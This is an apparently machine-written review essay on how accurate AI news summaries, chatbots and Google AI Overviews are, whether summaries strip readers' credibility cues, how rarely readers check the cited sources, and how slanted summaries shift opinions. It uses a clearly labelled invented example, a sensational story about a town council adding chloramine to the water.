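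The reviewers' employers have a stake in the result, because public broadcasters compete with these products for an audience. The EBU also used the study to call for more control over how AI companies use its members' work. The journalists knew they were grading AI, and they did not grade any human-written answers for comparison, so we can't tell from the study exactly how much worse off a person would be for asking an assistant instead of visiting the broadcaster's site. Still, it would be surprising if a fifth of the broadcasters' own articles contained inaccuracies serious enough to mislead. Project teams also rechecked every significant issue the journalists reported.

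The assistants were improving. In the BBC's share of the data, the proportion of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round, in December 2024, to 37% in mid-2025. The proportion with significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on that measure.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study in 2026, but Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions over two weeks in February, all based on that day's reporting from six regional BBC services. The best systems answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, even about events reported only hours earlier. Their scores dropped by 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words, which is closer to what a news reader sees.

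### The one-in-nine figure

The widely reported study *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11.0% of 98,020 claims in Google's AI Overviews were not supported by the pages cited for them. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into single factual claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. For instance, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although its own source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

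Only some of these searches were for news in the usual sense. About half concerned sports and 4% concerned politics. Overviews appeared for only 7.5% of the political searches and for 65% of searches phrased as questions.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers could not read the social media posts and videos that many overviews cite. If every affected claim had support there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the 11% figure, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers' software read them. Errors by the language model seem a smaller problem, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

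Xu and colleagues measured whether claims were supported, but not whether they were true. The AI company Oumi tested both, using 1,609 short factual questions with known answers, which are more like quiz questions than news. About 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported, while 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. So overviews with unsupported claims still usually answered the user's question correctly. Oumi did not check whether the additional facts in each overview were true, so readers might still pick up false claims about things they hadn't asked.

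A tool can also keep falsehoods out by choosing better sources. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites, the sites that the overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. The top link alone averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the overviews shown with it, so someone who opens only that link gets a slightly more credible source on average. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely independent of how faithful the overview was to them.

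Health overviews did best, with 94.8% of their claims supported. But this kind of audit can't detect what an overview leaves out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical searches, cites an audit of questions about pregnancy and baby care in which the vast majority of overviews omitted basic medical safeguards. Every sentence in such an answer could be accurate, and the answer could still give a parent a dangerous idea of what to do. A bullet that kept the words "a campaigner claims" but dropped the hospital's silence would also pass the test.

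### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Material | What counts against the tool | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | False narratives put to six chatbots | Anything short of a full debunk | Journalists | About 25% of answers |
| EBU | News questions put to four assistants | Any significant issue | Journalists | 45% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Same-day BBC news, best chatbots | Wrong choice from a list | Answer key | Under 10% of answers |
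| Xu and colleagues | Trending Google searches | Claim without clear support in cited pages | Language model | 11% of claims |
| Oumi | Quiz-like questions on Google | Wrong answer to the question | Language model | 9% of answers |

Reported error rates differ partly because some are measured per claim and others per answer. An AI Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a low error rate per claim can leave many answers with at least one error. In the data of Xu and colleagues, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. Someone who wanted an alarming headline could use the 58%, while Google could point to the 2.7% of claims in the same overviews that a cited page contradicted.

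The errors a study counts depend on who or what checks the claims. The journalists in the EBU study assessed accuracy, context, tone and whether opinion was distinguished from fact, and used their own judgment to decide what would mislead a reader. A language model that compares each sentence with a page can check 98,020 claims, but it will accept a false claim if the page makes the same claim.

In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), NewsGuard reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the reader uninformed but doesn't repeat the falsehood, so the 53% overstates how often they spread propaganda. However, the EBU report cites earlier NewsGuard research in which chatbots declined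 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, a change NewsGuard blamed for a rise in false answers.

None of the five tests in the table covers the browser button that summarises one open article. To answer a question, a chatbot has to find pages, work out which are current and combine them, and many of the errors in the EBU study came from those steps. Software that condenses a single page, like the browser summaries that Xia and colleagues audited, can't pick up a twenty-year-old article by mistake. But if it reads only that page, it has little chance of detecting that the page is wrong. It should therefore create fewer falsehoods than a chatbot, but also block fewer.

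Finally, the tests cover products that change quickly. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in the EBU study and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the report came out. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Newer models are generally more accurate, but they don't improve in every respect. When Google moved its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct answers in Oumi's test rose to 91%, as TechSpot reported. But the share of correct overviews that the cited pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% under the older model, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, to 57% under the newer one, calculated from Oumi's counts.

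## Does a summary remove the signs readers use to judge an article?

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (July 2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues audited the browser button that summarizes an open article, comparing 41,331 summaries with the 13,777 US political articles they came from. The summaries were mostly faithful and much calmer than the originals. The calmer tone matters for vigilance because readers use tone to judge credibility.

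### Checking summaries sentence by sentence

The researchers took articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning outlets, including The Guardian, Reuters and Fox News. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, and asked each browser for its default summary, as an ordinary user would.

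A language model measured each summary's accuracy by comparing it with the article, without checking whether the article itself was true. The model first split the summary into sentences that made sense on their own, then labelled each one supported, contradicted or unverifiable. "Unverifiable" means that the article neither confirms nor denies at least one fact in the sentence. On a sample of 880 sentences, the model's labels matched human ones 94% of the time.

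On average, the articles supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5% and left 14.7% unverifiable. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%), followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). The outlet's politics made almost no difference. Summaries in the sample averaged about ten sentences, so a typical one had one or two that were contradicted or unverifiable. Every sentence was supported in only 12% of Chrome's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 42% of Comet's.

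Most of the problems were small. Of the 880 sampled sentences, 163 failed the human check, but 19 only added accurate background and another 19 drew on text elsewhere on the web page. One "contradicted" sentence was right, because the summary had corrected the article's error in the title of a book by Anthony Fauci. Nine sentences, about 1% of the sample, contained made-up information, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten was affected.

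The most common error, crediting words or actions to the wrong people, is more worrying for vigilance. It appeared in 51 of the 163 sentences, often because the summary had merged two speakers. In an article about planned immigration raids in Chicago, for example, one rights advocate gave the details, including a figure of about 200 agents, while local officials said only that raids were expected in several cities. The summary attributed the details to advocates and officials together, so its readers would think that officials had also given the figure.

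### What happens to the tone

Xia and colleagues also used automated classifiers to rate the tone of every article and summary. The table shows averages for the three browsers. "Clickbait" covers exaggerated or misleading headlines, needless repetition, and answers held back until the end.

| Feature | Articles that had it | Share of these with a summary that reduced it | How often summaries added it |
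|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 8,198 | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 10,693 | 21.2% | 11.7% |
| Negative language | 6,759 | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Personal tone | 3,035 | 72.7% | 1.7% |
| Clickbait | 268 | 86.6% | 0.2% |

Fear is the partial exception, because some summaries added it. The researchers read these summaries and found that compression was usually the cause. An MSNBC article had 20 paragraphs on whether Americans would get promised "dividend checks" from government savings, with detailed sums and quotes from both sides. The summaries opened by stating flatly that the checks would almost certainly never come. A summary can therefore sound more certain than its source even when its adjectives are milder, and readers also judge an article by how confident it sounds.

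The summaries also reduced political slant, but not evenly. About a third of articles on Democrats got a more neutral summary, whether they were favourable or hostile. For Republicans, the figures were 41.2% of favourable articles and 22.6% of hostile ones. The gap was wider in Edge, at 53% and 24%.

Some of this gap may be bias against Republicans. Edge introduced its summary as "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. But the articles themselves explain part of the gap. In a small sample that the researchers read, praise tended to lie in the framing and the choice of quotes, which a summary easily drops, whereas criticism was often the substance of the article. Attacks on Democrats were also more often a side theme in articles praising Republicans, and so easier to leave out. Whatever the cause, readers who would have recognised an article as advocacy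 are less likely to do so from a neutral summary.

The audit measured only texts, so it can't show whether summaries led anyone to judge the news better or worse. It also provides little evidence about the articles for which tone matters most. Only 2% of the sample used clickbait, and the researchers had to drop two sites they had considered, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently refused to summarise them. They also didn't rate how well summaries preserve an article's sourcing, reasoning that the scores would be uninformative because a summary always attributes its claims to the article. The audit therefore leaves out some of the cues a careful reader most needs, such as who made a claim and on what evidence.

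### A false story before and after

Suppose that an anonymous website, Eastmere Uncovered, also covers the town's water:

> **They're POISONING your kids' bath water!** The cowards on Eastmere council will pump chloramine into YOUR taps from March, and they're praying you won't notice. A water engineer, too scared to give a name, told us that levels in a secret trial hit NINE TIMES the legal limit. We emailed the council at 11.40 last night and got no answer. What are they hiding? Share this before they delete it!

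There was no trial. A browser might reduce the story to this:

> Eastmere council will add chloramine to the town's water from March. According to a water engineer, levels in a trial reached nine times the legal limit. The council did not respond to a request for comment.

The article supports all three sentences, so this summary would score 100% for accuracy in the audit. But it leaves out the capitals, the plea to share, the time of the email and the fact that the engineer is anonymous. It replaces them with phrases that careful newspapers use, so a story that looked unreliable now looks like a news agency report.

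People who worry about lost credibility cues are thinking of cases like this. Xia and colleagues mention a related argument, that the words a journalist chooses can make the journalist's bias easier to see.

Defenders of summaries can reply that the original was written to make people angry, and that angry readers are less likely to ask whether the trial happened. The summary puts the central claim in one plain sentence, so a reader can ask who measured the levels. Sensational wording is also an unreliable sign of misinformation, as with the Courier's "Fury" headline.

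How much readers lose when a summary removes a warning sign depends on how well that sign separates false stories from true ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are false, and 60 of the false ones and 180 of the true ones are sensational. A sensational article then has a 25% chance of being false, and a calm one about 5%. If software rewrites all 1,000 in the same calm style, the reader can only assume a 10% chance for each and no longer knows which to check first. But a reader who rejected every sensational article would miss 180 true stories while avoiding 60 false ones. If sensational wording were equally common in true and false articles, removing it would not make the false ones harder to identify.

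For some subjects, emotional language is a real warning sign. *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (2025), an analysis of health-related texts, found that false stories about COVID-19 used emotional and persuasive words more often than factual content did. But the false stories mostly lacked obvious emotional punctuation, so readers may have missed this sign even in the original texts.

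A summary can remove an article's sensational style and still show that its evidence is weak. The browser could have written, "An anonymous website claims, citing an unnamed engineer, that a trial exceeded the legal limit." That sentence is as calm as the browser's version, and it keeps the cues that bear most directly on whether the claim is true.

### Do readers treat emotional wording as a warning?

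The most direct evidence that summaries remove these signs comes from Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*. In two experiments, they varied the emotional language in false headlines while keeping the factual claim the same. When no fact-check was shown, people believed the more emotional version significantly less. If that holds for whole articles, a tool that makes a false story's language less emotional could make the story more believable without changing its claims.

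Because all these headlines were false, the result could reflect general suspicion instead of discernment. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that readers' ratings of how emotional and how biased a statement was were strongly correlated, which suggests that they don't clearly separate the two. This suspicion may also fade. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes research in which intense wording made people sceptical at first, but they later came to believe the claims. A calm summary, which removes the intense wording, might then do most of its harm in the first hours, when people decide whether to share a story.

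Other experiments support the hopeful view, though they changed how people approached headlines, not the wording. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, encouraged some people to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason, and gave a third group neither instruction. Those told to rely on emotion believed false headlines slightly more, by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, and were a little worse at telling true from false. So emotional wording may put readers on guard, while an emotional state of mind may make them more gullible, and a summary that removes the wording could affect both.

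Which effect is larger may depend on the emotion. In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues found that people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines provoked more emotion. The exception was anger, the emotion that the browsers reduced most often. The link between emotion and discernment was a correlation, and teaching people techniques for controlling their emotions did not improve their discernment. Calming readers down is therefore less likely to be enough to make them better judges.

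### Neutral rewrites and trust

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested the effect of using AI to neutralise partisan wording. They selected the ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC that conservatives in a pilot study trusted least. Participants rated all ten on seven-point scales, with each headline randomly shown either in its original form or as rewritten by an OpenAI model.

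In the first experiment, with 176 Republicans, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". Trust rose by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Participants didn't find the headlines significantly less biased either.

In the second study, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, the model could rewrite whole sentences. It changed a headline that called a Trump policy "a license to discriminate" to say the policy was "viewed as permitting discrimination". Trust rose by 0.37 points among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals. The gain was largest among people with little trust in the media.

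The first result seems to conflict with Phillips and colleagues' finding, but the word swaps were mild. The model could normally make no more than two edits per sentence, and the replacements had to stay somewhat emotive. The participants were also judging opinions from the other side of politics, which they may have distrusted however mild the wording.

The second result is hard to apply to summaries because the rewrites weakened the claims as well as calming the language. They attributed the accusation to unnamed critics and added words such as "could", and it is reasonable to put more trust in a headline that claims less. When a separate group of conservatives compared the two versions, 38% of their judgements were that a factual claim had changed. Browser summaries also recast whole sentences, but in the cases of added fear that Xia and colleagues examined, they weakened the hedges.

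Greater trust also doesn't mean better judgement. Feroz and Kunst did not choose headlines for being true or false, so they could not measure how well readers told true from false. They warn that the same method would make readers more receptive to misinformation if applied to false content. Greater trust in the Eastmere Uncovered story would therefore be a bad result.

Simulated readers are cheaper than real ones, so companies might use them to test such rewrites. Feroz and Kunst tested simulated readers with six OpenAI models, giving each simulated reader the profile of a real participant. All six models predicted that the word swaps would raise trust, although the swaps had not done so among human readers.

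### How much the full article helps

Besides tone, the cues in an article include quotes from outside experts, faulty logic, bad grammar and signs that the writer has an agenda. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, measured the combined effect of such cues by giving people different amounts of the same article.

On ten days in early 2020, the researchers automatically selected the most popular new article from each of five groups of sites, two mainstream and three low-quality. Within about two days of publication, 7,274 people recruited online each judged three articles. Some saw only the headline and opening, while others saw the full text, and the source was shown to some readers in each group. They could call the central claim true, call it false or misleading, or say they couldn't tell. An answer counted as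 correct if it matched the most common verdict among a panel of professional fact-checkers. The panel was unanimous on a little under half of the articles.

The full text raised the share of correct answers by 8.9 percentage points when readers did not know the source and by 5.9 points when they did. Aslett, Godel and colleagues (2021) report starting points of 50.6% and 53.5% in a working paper of the same title, so readers of the full text got between 59% and 60% right whether or not they knew the source. This is evidence that article text contains useful cues, but also that people who have all of them are still often wrong.

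Seeing the source made people who had the full text 7 points less likely to believe an article from a low-quality site and 4.3 points more likely to believe one from a mainstream site. When people had only the headline and opening, the drop was 6 points and the increase disappeared. The researchers suggest that a website's design and advertisements add to the effect of its name. These shifts are usually in the right direction, but low-quality sites also publish true stories, which may be why the source added so little to the overall score once people had the full text.

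People who use a browser's summary button still see the outlet's name and design, unlike many chatbot users. But the 8.9 points don't measure the effect of reading a summary for either group. A good summary includes far more of the article than a headline does, and may preserve the attribution and evidence that helped people in the experiment. But a summary may be worse than the headline if it removes warning signs that a headline like the one on Eastmere Uncovered still has. Testing people on AI summaries of false articles would answer the question, but neither this study nor the one on AI rewrites did so.

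Readers who want more than a summary can also search online, but that may not replace what the article would have shown them. In a second experiment, Aslett and colleagues gave 3,006 people full articles with their sources and encouraged about half to search online for more evidence. Searching made people 7.1 points more likely to believe true articles, but also 5.9 points more likely to believe false or misleading ones. The share who correctly rejected the false articles did not change, so the extra believers would otherwise have said they couldn't tell. The researchers suspect that searches so soon after publication mostly turned up other sites repeating the same story.

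## Do readers check the sources behind a summary?

Most AI answers come with links, so a reader who doubts the sentence about Dunholt can usually open its source. Records of how people use Google suggest that very few open these links.

### After an AI answer on Google

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, produced the best-known figures. Throughout March 2025, 900 US adults let software record their web browsing, which included 91,121 visits to Google search pages. In April, Pew's researchers repeated the searches, noted which produced an AI Overview (18% did), and saved the first three sources each Overview cited. They then looked at which page each person had opened after each search.

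People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

The 1% is approximate. The researchers would have missed clicks on a fourth source, or on a page that Google cited in March but not in April. But as Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) explains, they also counted a click as an Overview click whenever the link appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results. Even if the true figure were several times higher, such clicks would still be rare.

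The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret because Google shows Overviews much more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "eastmere courier" wants the newspaper's site and will click, while someone who types "is chloramine in tap water safe" wants an answer and may leave without clicking, whether or not AI wrote the answer. In Pew's data, people clicked less after questions even when no Overview appeared.

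Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusted for the length and form of each search and for each person's general tendency to click. The odds of clicking a result were still roughly half as high when there was an Overview. The researchers make no claim about cause, and no such model can account for everything a searcher wanted. Few of these searches had much to do with news, and only about 5% of the Overviews linked to a news site.

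In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested cause and effect with an experiment. Early in 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed an extension in their Chrome browsers for two weeks. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

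When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose Overviews the extension had removed. The first group made no outside click in 72% of these searches, and the second in 54%. When a search didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as one would expect if the Overviews caused the difference. The remaining participants, whom the extension sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, clicked even less, but so many of them dropped out or bypassed it that the comparison is weak.

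People clicked far more in this experiment than in Pew's study, with or without an Overview, probably in part because the methods differed. Agarwal and Sen recorded every click on the results page and required participants to be active desktop users, while Pew's researchers looked only at the next page and had to match it to results collected weeks later. So the drop in clicking is better established than any particular click rate.

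The drop came almost entirely from searches where the Overview was at the top of the page. In those searches, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the Overview and 0.60 without it. When it was lower down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. Google chose where the Overview appeared, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways too. Hiding the Overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search for people who had said they were comfortable using AI tools, and about 0.15 for the rest.

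Agarwal and Sen later reported that people who clicked spent about as long on the site, and left again as quickly, whether or not they had Overviews. AI answers could be defended on the grounds that they only save people pointless visits and that anyone who still clicks is reading with more care, but this result suggests otherwise. If the Overviews had mainly removed idle visits, the remaining ones should have been longer on average.

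### What a click can show

Readers may click less without checking less. A vigilant reader may see that the link beside the Dunholt sentence leads to a small local paper and decide, without opening it, not to believe the sentence until the hospital comments. Another may open the Courier's story from an AI answer to find out which day in March the switch happens, and close it before the ninth paragraph without checking anything. Opening more pages doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In the experiment by Aslett and colleagues, people who searched online became more likely to believe false articles.

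Search companies have a similar problem telling whether a person who clicks nothing has found the answer or given up. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft watched recordings of whole search sessions. They rated 53.2% of the searches without a click as successful and 6.5% of the searches with a click as unsuccessful. These rates are not typical, since the researchers deliberately included many difficult sessions, but they show how little one can infer from clicks alone. The judges rated whether people seemed to get what they came for, so someone satisfied with a false answer could easily have counted as a success.

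Click data is more useful as an upper limit on how often readers check. To judge whether a summary is faithful, readers normally have to open the source, unless they have already read it. If people open a cited source in 1% of visits, they can't be comparing Overviews with those sources much more often than that. Adding the 8% of visits in which people clicked an ordinary result, sometimes perhaps for a second opinion, raises the limit to about 9%. As the checking rule implies, not checking may often be reasonable, because few searches are worth even a minute of it.

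The only large experiment here on news readers had more encouraging results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 people who searched the Washington Post's website in October and early November 2024. The newspaper randomly gave some of them an AI answer, citing up to five of its own articles, above the usual list of results. The share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower in this group, but 14% of searches led to a click on a cited article. That is far above the 1% in Pew's study, though the two settings differ in almost every way. People who search a newspaper's archive have come to read its articles, and the links led to a publisher they had already chosen.

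The totals also moved in an unexpected direction. Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search, but they searched 29% more often, and each ended up opening 6% more articles. Someone who counted clicks per search would conclude that AI answers discourage reading, while someone who counted articles per reader would conclude the opposite. (In Agarwal and Sen's experiment the number of searches barely changed, so the loss of clicks on Google was a real loss.)

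Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click to get more detail, verify an answer or fill gaps in it, and the study's data can't separate these motives. The experiment also couldn't show whether AI answers lead people to compare publishers, because every article came from the Post.

### What chatbot users say they do

Surveys can ask people about their motives, but the answers depend on memory and honesty. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 33% of people who use chatbots for news said they ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a source is. This use ranked higher in places with less press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in some countries where trust in news is low, such as Hungary.

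Survey respondents who click through to original stories also gave their reasons. Wanting more detail was the main reason in every group, but chatbot users mentioned it less (51%) than users of search engines (59%) or social media (60%). They were more likely than either group to say that they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source. Chatbots may make people warier, or wary people may be drawn to chatbots, whose users tend to follow the news closely. Chatbot answers may also contain enough detail that doubt is one of the few remaining reasons to click.

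Across the survey's 27 countries and territories, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news at all, which implies that about 44% of chatbot news users always or often click through.

The researcher Amy Ross Arguedas makes the same point in the Reuters Institute's podcast about the survey, *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026). She also gives usage figures that allow a similar calculation for two countries. The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the last column shows the range of values consistent with that rounding.

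| | Often or always click through, of all respondents | Use chatbots for news, of all respondents | Often or always click through, of chatbot news users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 markets | 4% | 9% | 37–53% |
| South Korea | 8% | 14% | 52–63% |
| United Kingdom | 1% | 4% | 11–43% |

These figures may be too high. Ross Arguedas warns that people may not remember what they did, or may give the answer that sounds responsible. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded users' behaviour and found less clicking. ChatGPT's users were the most active, and they clicked on its references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Satisfaction was high for every chatbot, even one whose references were often inaccurate. The self-reports and the recorded clicks don't strictly conflict, since a person can feel that they "often" click while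 ignoring most of the links they see. Neither can be compared directly with Pew's 1%, which is about search pages, where many people did not ask for an AI answer.

### Links as reassurance

Interviews help explain why people who know that AI makes errors still don't click the links. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews with 20 people by Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University's Generative AI in the Newsroom project, and his colleagues. All 20 preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher. They knew the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes. They still turned to established outlets for important stories.

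Many of them scanned the citations for a name they trusted, such as CNN, without opening the links. Some called this a "transitive property", meaning that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. This quick check is a form of vigilance towards the publisher, and it would expose an answer that relied entirely on Eastmere Uncovered. But the reasoning works only if the answer accurately reflects what CNN reported, and sourcing was the assistants' most common serious failing in the EBU and BBC study. When Meta AI attributed a fake video to Le Point, scanning for a trusted name would not have caught the error, because Le Point is a respected publisher.

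The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, found the same habit in a separate study, *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers interviewed 53 people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news, and watched them use the tools on a shared screen. Most participants treated the presence of sources as proof of accuracy. One American said checking was unnecessary because "you can always double check if you want to".

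Visible sources may give a company a reason to keep its summaries accurate even if most readers never check them, but only if someone does check and the company suffers when they find errors. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

Most of CNTI's interviewees did check some things, when the stakes were high or when an answer conflicted with what they already believed. Several confirmed legal procedures with a government website or a law firm, which is consistent with the checking rule. Relying on a sense that something is off is riskier, because it works only for people who, like the nurse in Dunholt, know enough to notice the error. One interviewee noticed that a chatbot had supplied last year's football schedule, and a lawyer caught invented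 facts about court cases. A reader who already thinks the council is reckless would not be surprised to read that forty people were in hospital, so readers are least likely to check false claims that suit their opinions.

Bad experiences didn't change these habits much. Well over half of the interviewees recalled getting wrong information from a chatbot, but few could describe a specific case and none had stopped using the tools. They tended to correct a chatbot gently and try again, though many of them were harsh about the news media.

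A minority were much more careful. One person in the study's case histories, who distrusted Indian television news, followed the war in Gaza by asking ChatGPT a question, reading the linked articles in full, comparing them with the summary, and asking the next question based on what they had learned. The chatbot seems to have led this person to read more original journalism. Both interview studies are small, and CNTI's researchers avoid putting numbers on most habits, so we can't tell how common such readers are.

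### Who gets the blame

Readers may trust an AI answer more because it cites a news outlet, but they can also blame the outlet for the answer's errors. In 2025 the BBC and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 2,000 UK adults on AI and news. Just over a third trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, rising to almost half of those under 35, according to the foreword to the EBU and BBC report. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that 36% said AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules. But 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when the summary introduced the error, and 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

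The BBC has an interest in this subject after Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione. People also tend to agree with survey statements, so the 35% may be a little high. Still, it suggests that errors in summaries can make some readers more vigilant towards the outlet when the summary is at fault. Someone who discovers that nobody in Dunholt went to hospital may conclude that the Courier makes things up, although the browser turned a campaigner's claim into a fact. Sometimes the outlet is at fault, as when Copilot repeated an out-of-date CBC story about NATO. A reader who never opens the source can't tell whether the outlet or the summary introduced the error, and so can't learn which to distrust.

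### Asking one AI about another

When CNTI's interviewees did check a chatbot's answer, the most common method seemed to be asking a second chatbot. This takes less effort than reading an article, and it can work. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 out of 100 claims wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The second will be right on nine of the ten claims that the first got wrong, so comparing them exposes nine errors. It will also be wrong on nine of the 90 claims that the first got right. The reader then has to settle 18 disagreements some other way, half of them false alarms, which is still far easier than checking all 100 claims.

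Comparing two chatbots' answers fails when their mistakes come from the same source. If both rely on the same false web page for eight of the ten errors, they will agree on those eight, and the reader will feel surer of them than before. Shared errors are most likely where few sources exist, as with the Dunholt story.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on chatbot answers to questions outside the news, some participants checked answers with other AI tools and others used only non-AI sources. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot went to non-AI sources. Participants' existing trust in chatbots was the best predictor of whether they checked. Knowing more about chatbots did not predict how often they checked, but it did make them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This is a reason to be careful with measures that count checks, because how well people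 check may matter more than how often.

It also bears on the one-third of chatbot news users who ask the tool whether a source is reliable. They question reliability, which many readers don't, and in a country with a controlled press they may have few better places to ask. But while they question the publisher, they rely on the tool's judgment. That is of some concern because Hagar's earlier research found that AI models did not distinguish well between sources of differing expertise and credibility. Newer models may do better.

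Relying on someone else's judgement can be sensible when there are good reasons to trust them, as with a librarian or a doctor. CNTI's interviewees mostly lacked such reasons, because few understood how either chatbots or newsrooms work. So whether asking an AI counts as vigilance depends on what the reader asks and does next. A reader who types "Is the Eastmere Courier reliable?" may learn, correctly, that it is a long-established local paper, and so believe the Dunholt claim more firmly. But if they ask who counted the forty patients and then open the page to see, they are using the chatbot to do their own checking.

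## How far do summaries change what readers believe and remember?

Since most readers don't open the sources, a summary's wording can largely determine what they take away from a story. Experiments have measured how summaries affect people's opinions, memories and depth of knowledge. But these effects don't always mean that readers have become less vigilant. For example, someone who believes a summary's report that the Eastmere council voted seven to four is using the summary as intended.

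An experiment can show that a summary makes readers less vigilant only if the summary misleads them in a way they could have noticed, and the experiment compares their judgments with how they would have judged without it. To show that AI is the cause, the experiment must also have some participants read a similar summary written by a person. Experiments rarely meet both conditions.

### One-sided summaries of search results

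Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether a slanted summary sways people who can see the other side on the same page. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed, in random order, four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral. About four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary drew only on those 12 results, so it added no information.

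Participants then gave their opinions on six-point scales. Those who had seen a summary of benefits rated the food or practice 0.38 points more favourably than people who had seen no summary, and those who had seen a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points less favourably. These effects are fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Summaries of harms also shifted intentions and views on regulation by about a third of a point, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

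A summary of harms changed attitudes more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle, by about a quarter of a point. The summary's position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views, or to the effect of summaries of benefits.

Trust in AI mattered more consistently. Summaries of benefits had a detectable effect on attitudes only among people who rated their trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6. Summaries of harms had a larger effect on intentions and policy views among people with more trust, but not a larger effect on attitudes. The researchers asked about trust after people had seen the page, so the summary may have influenced some of their answers.

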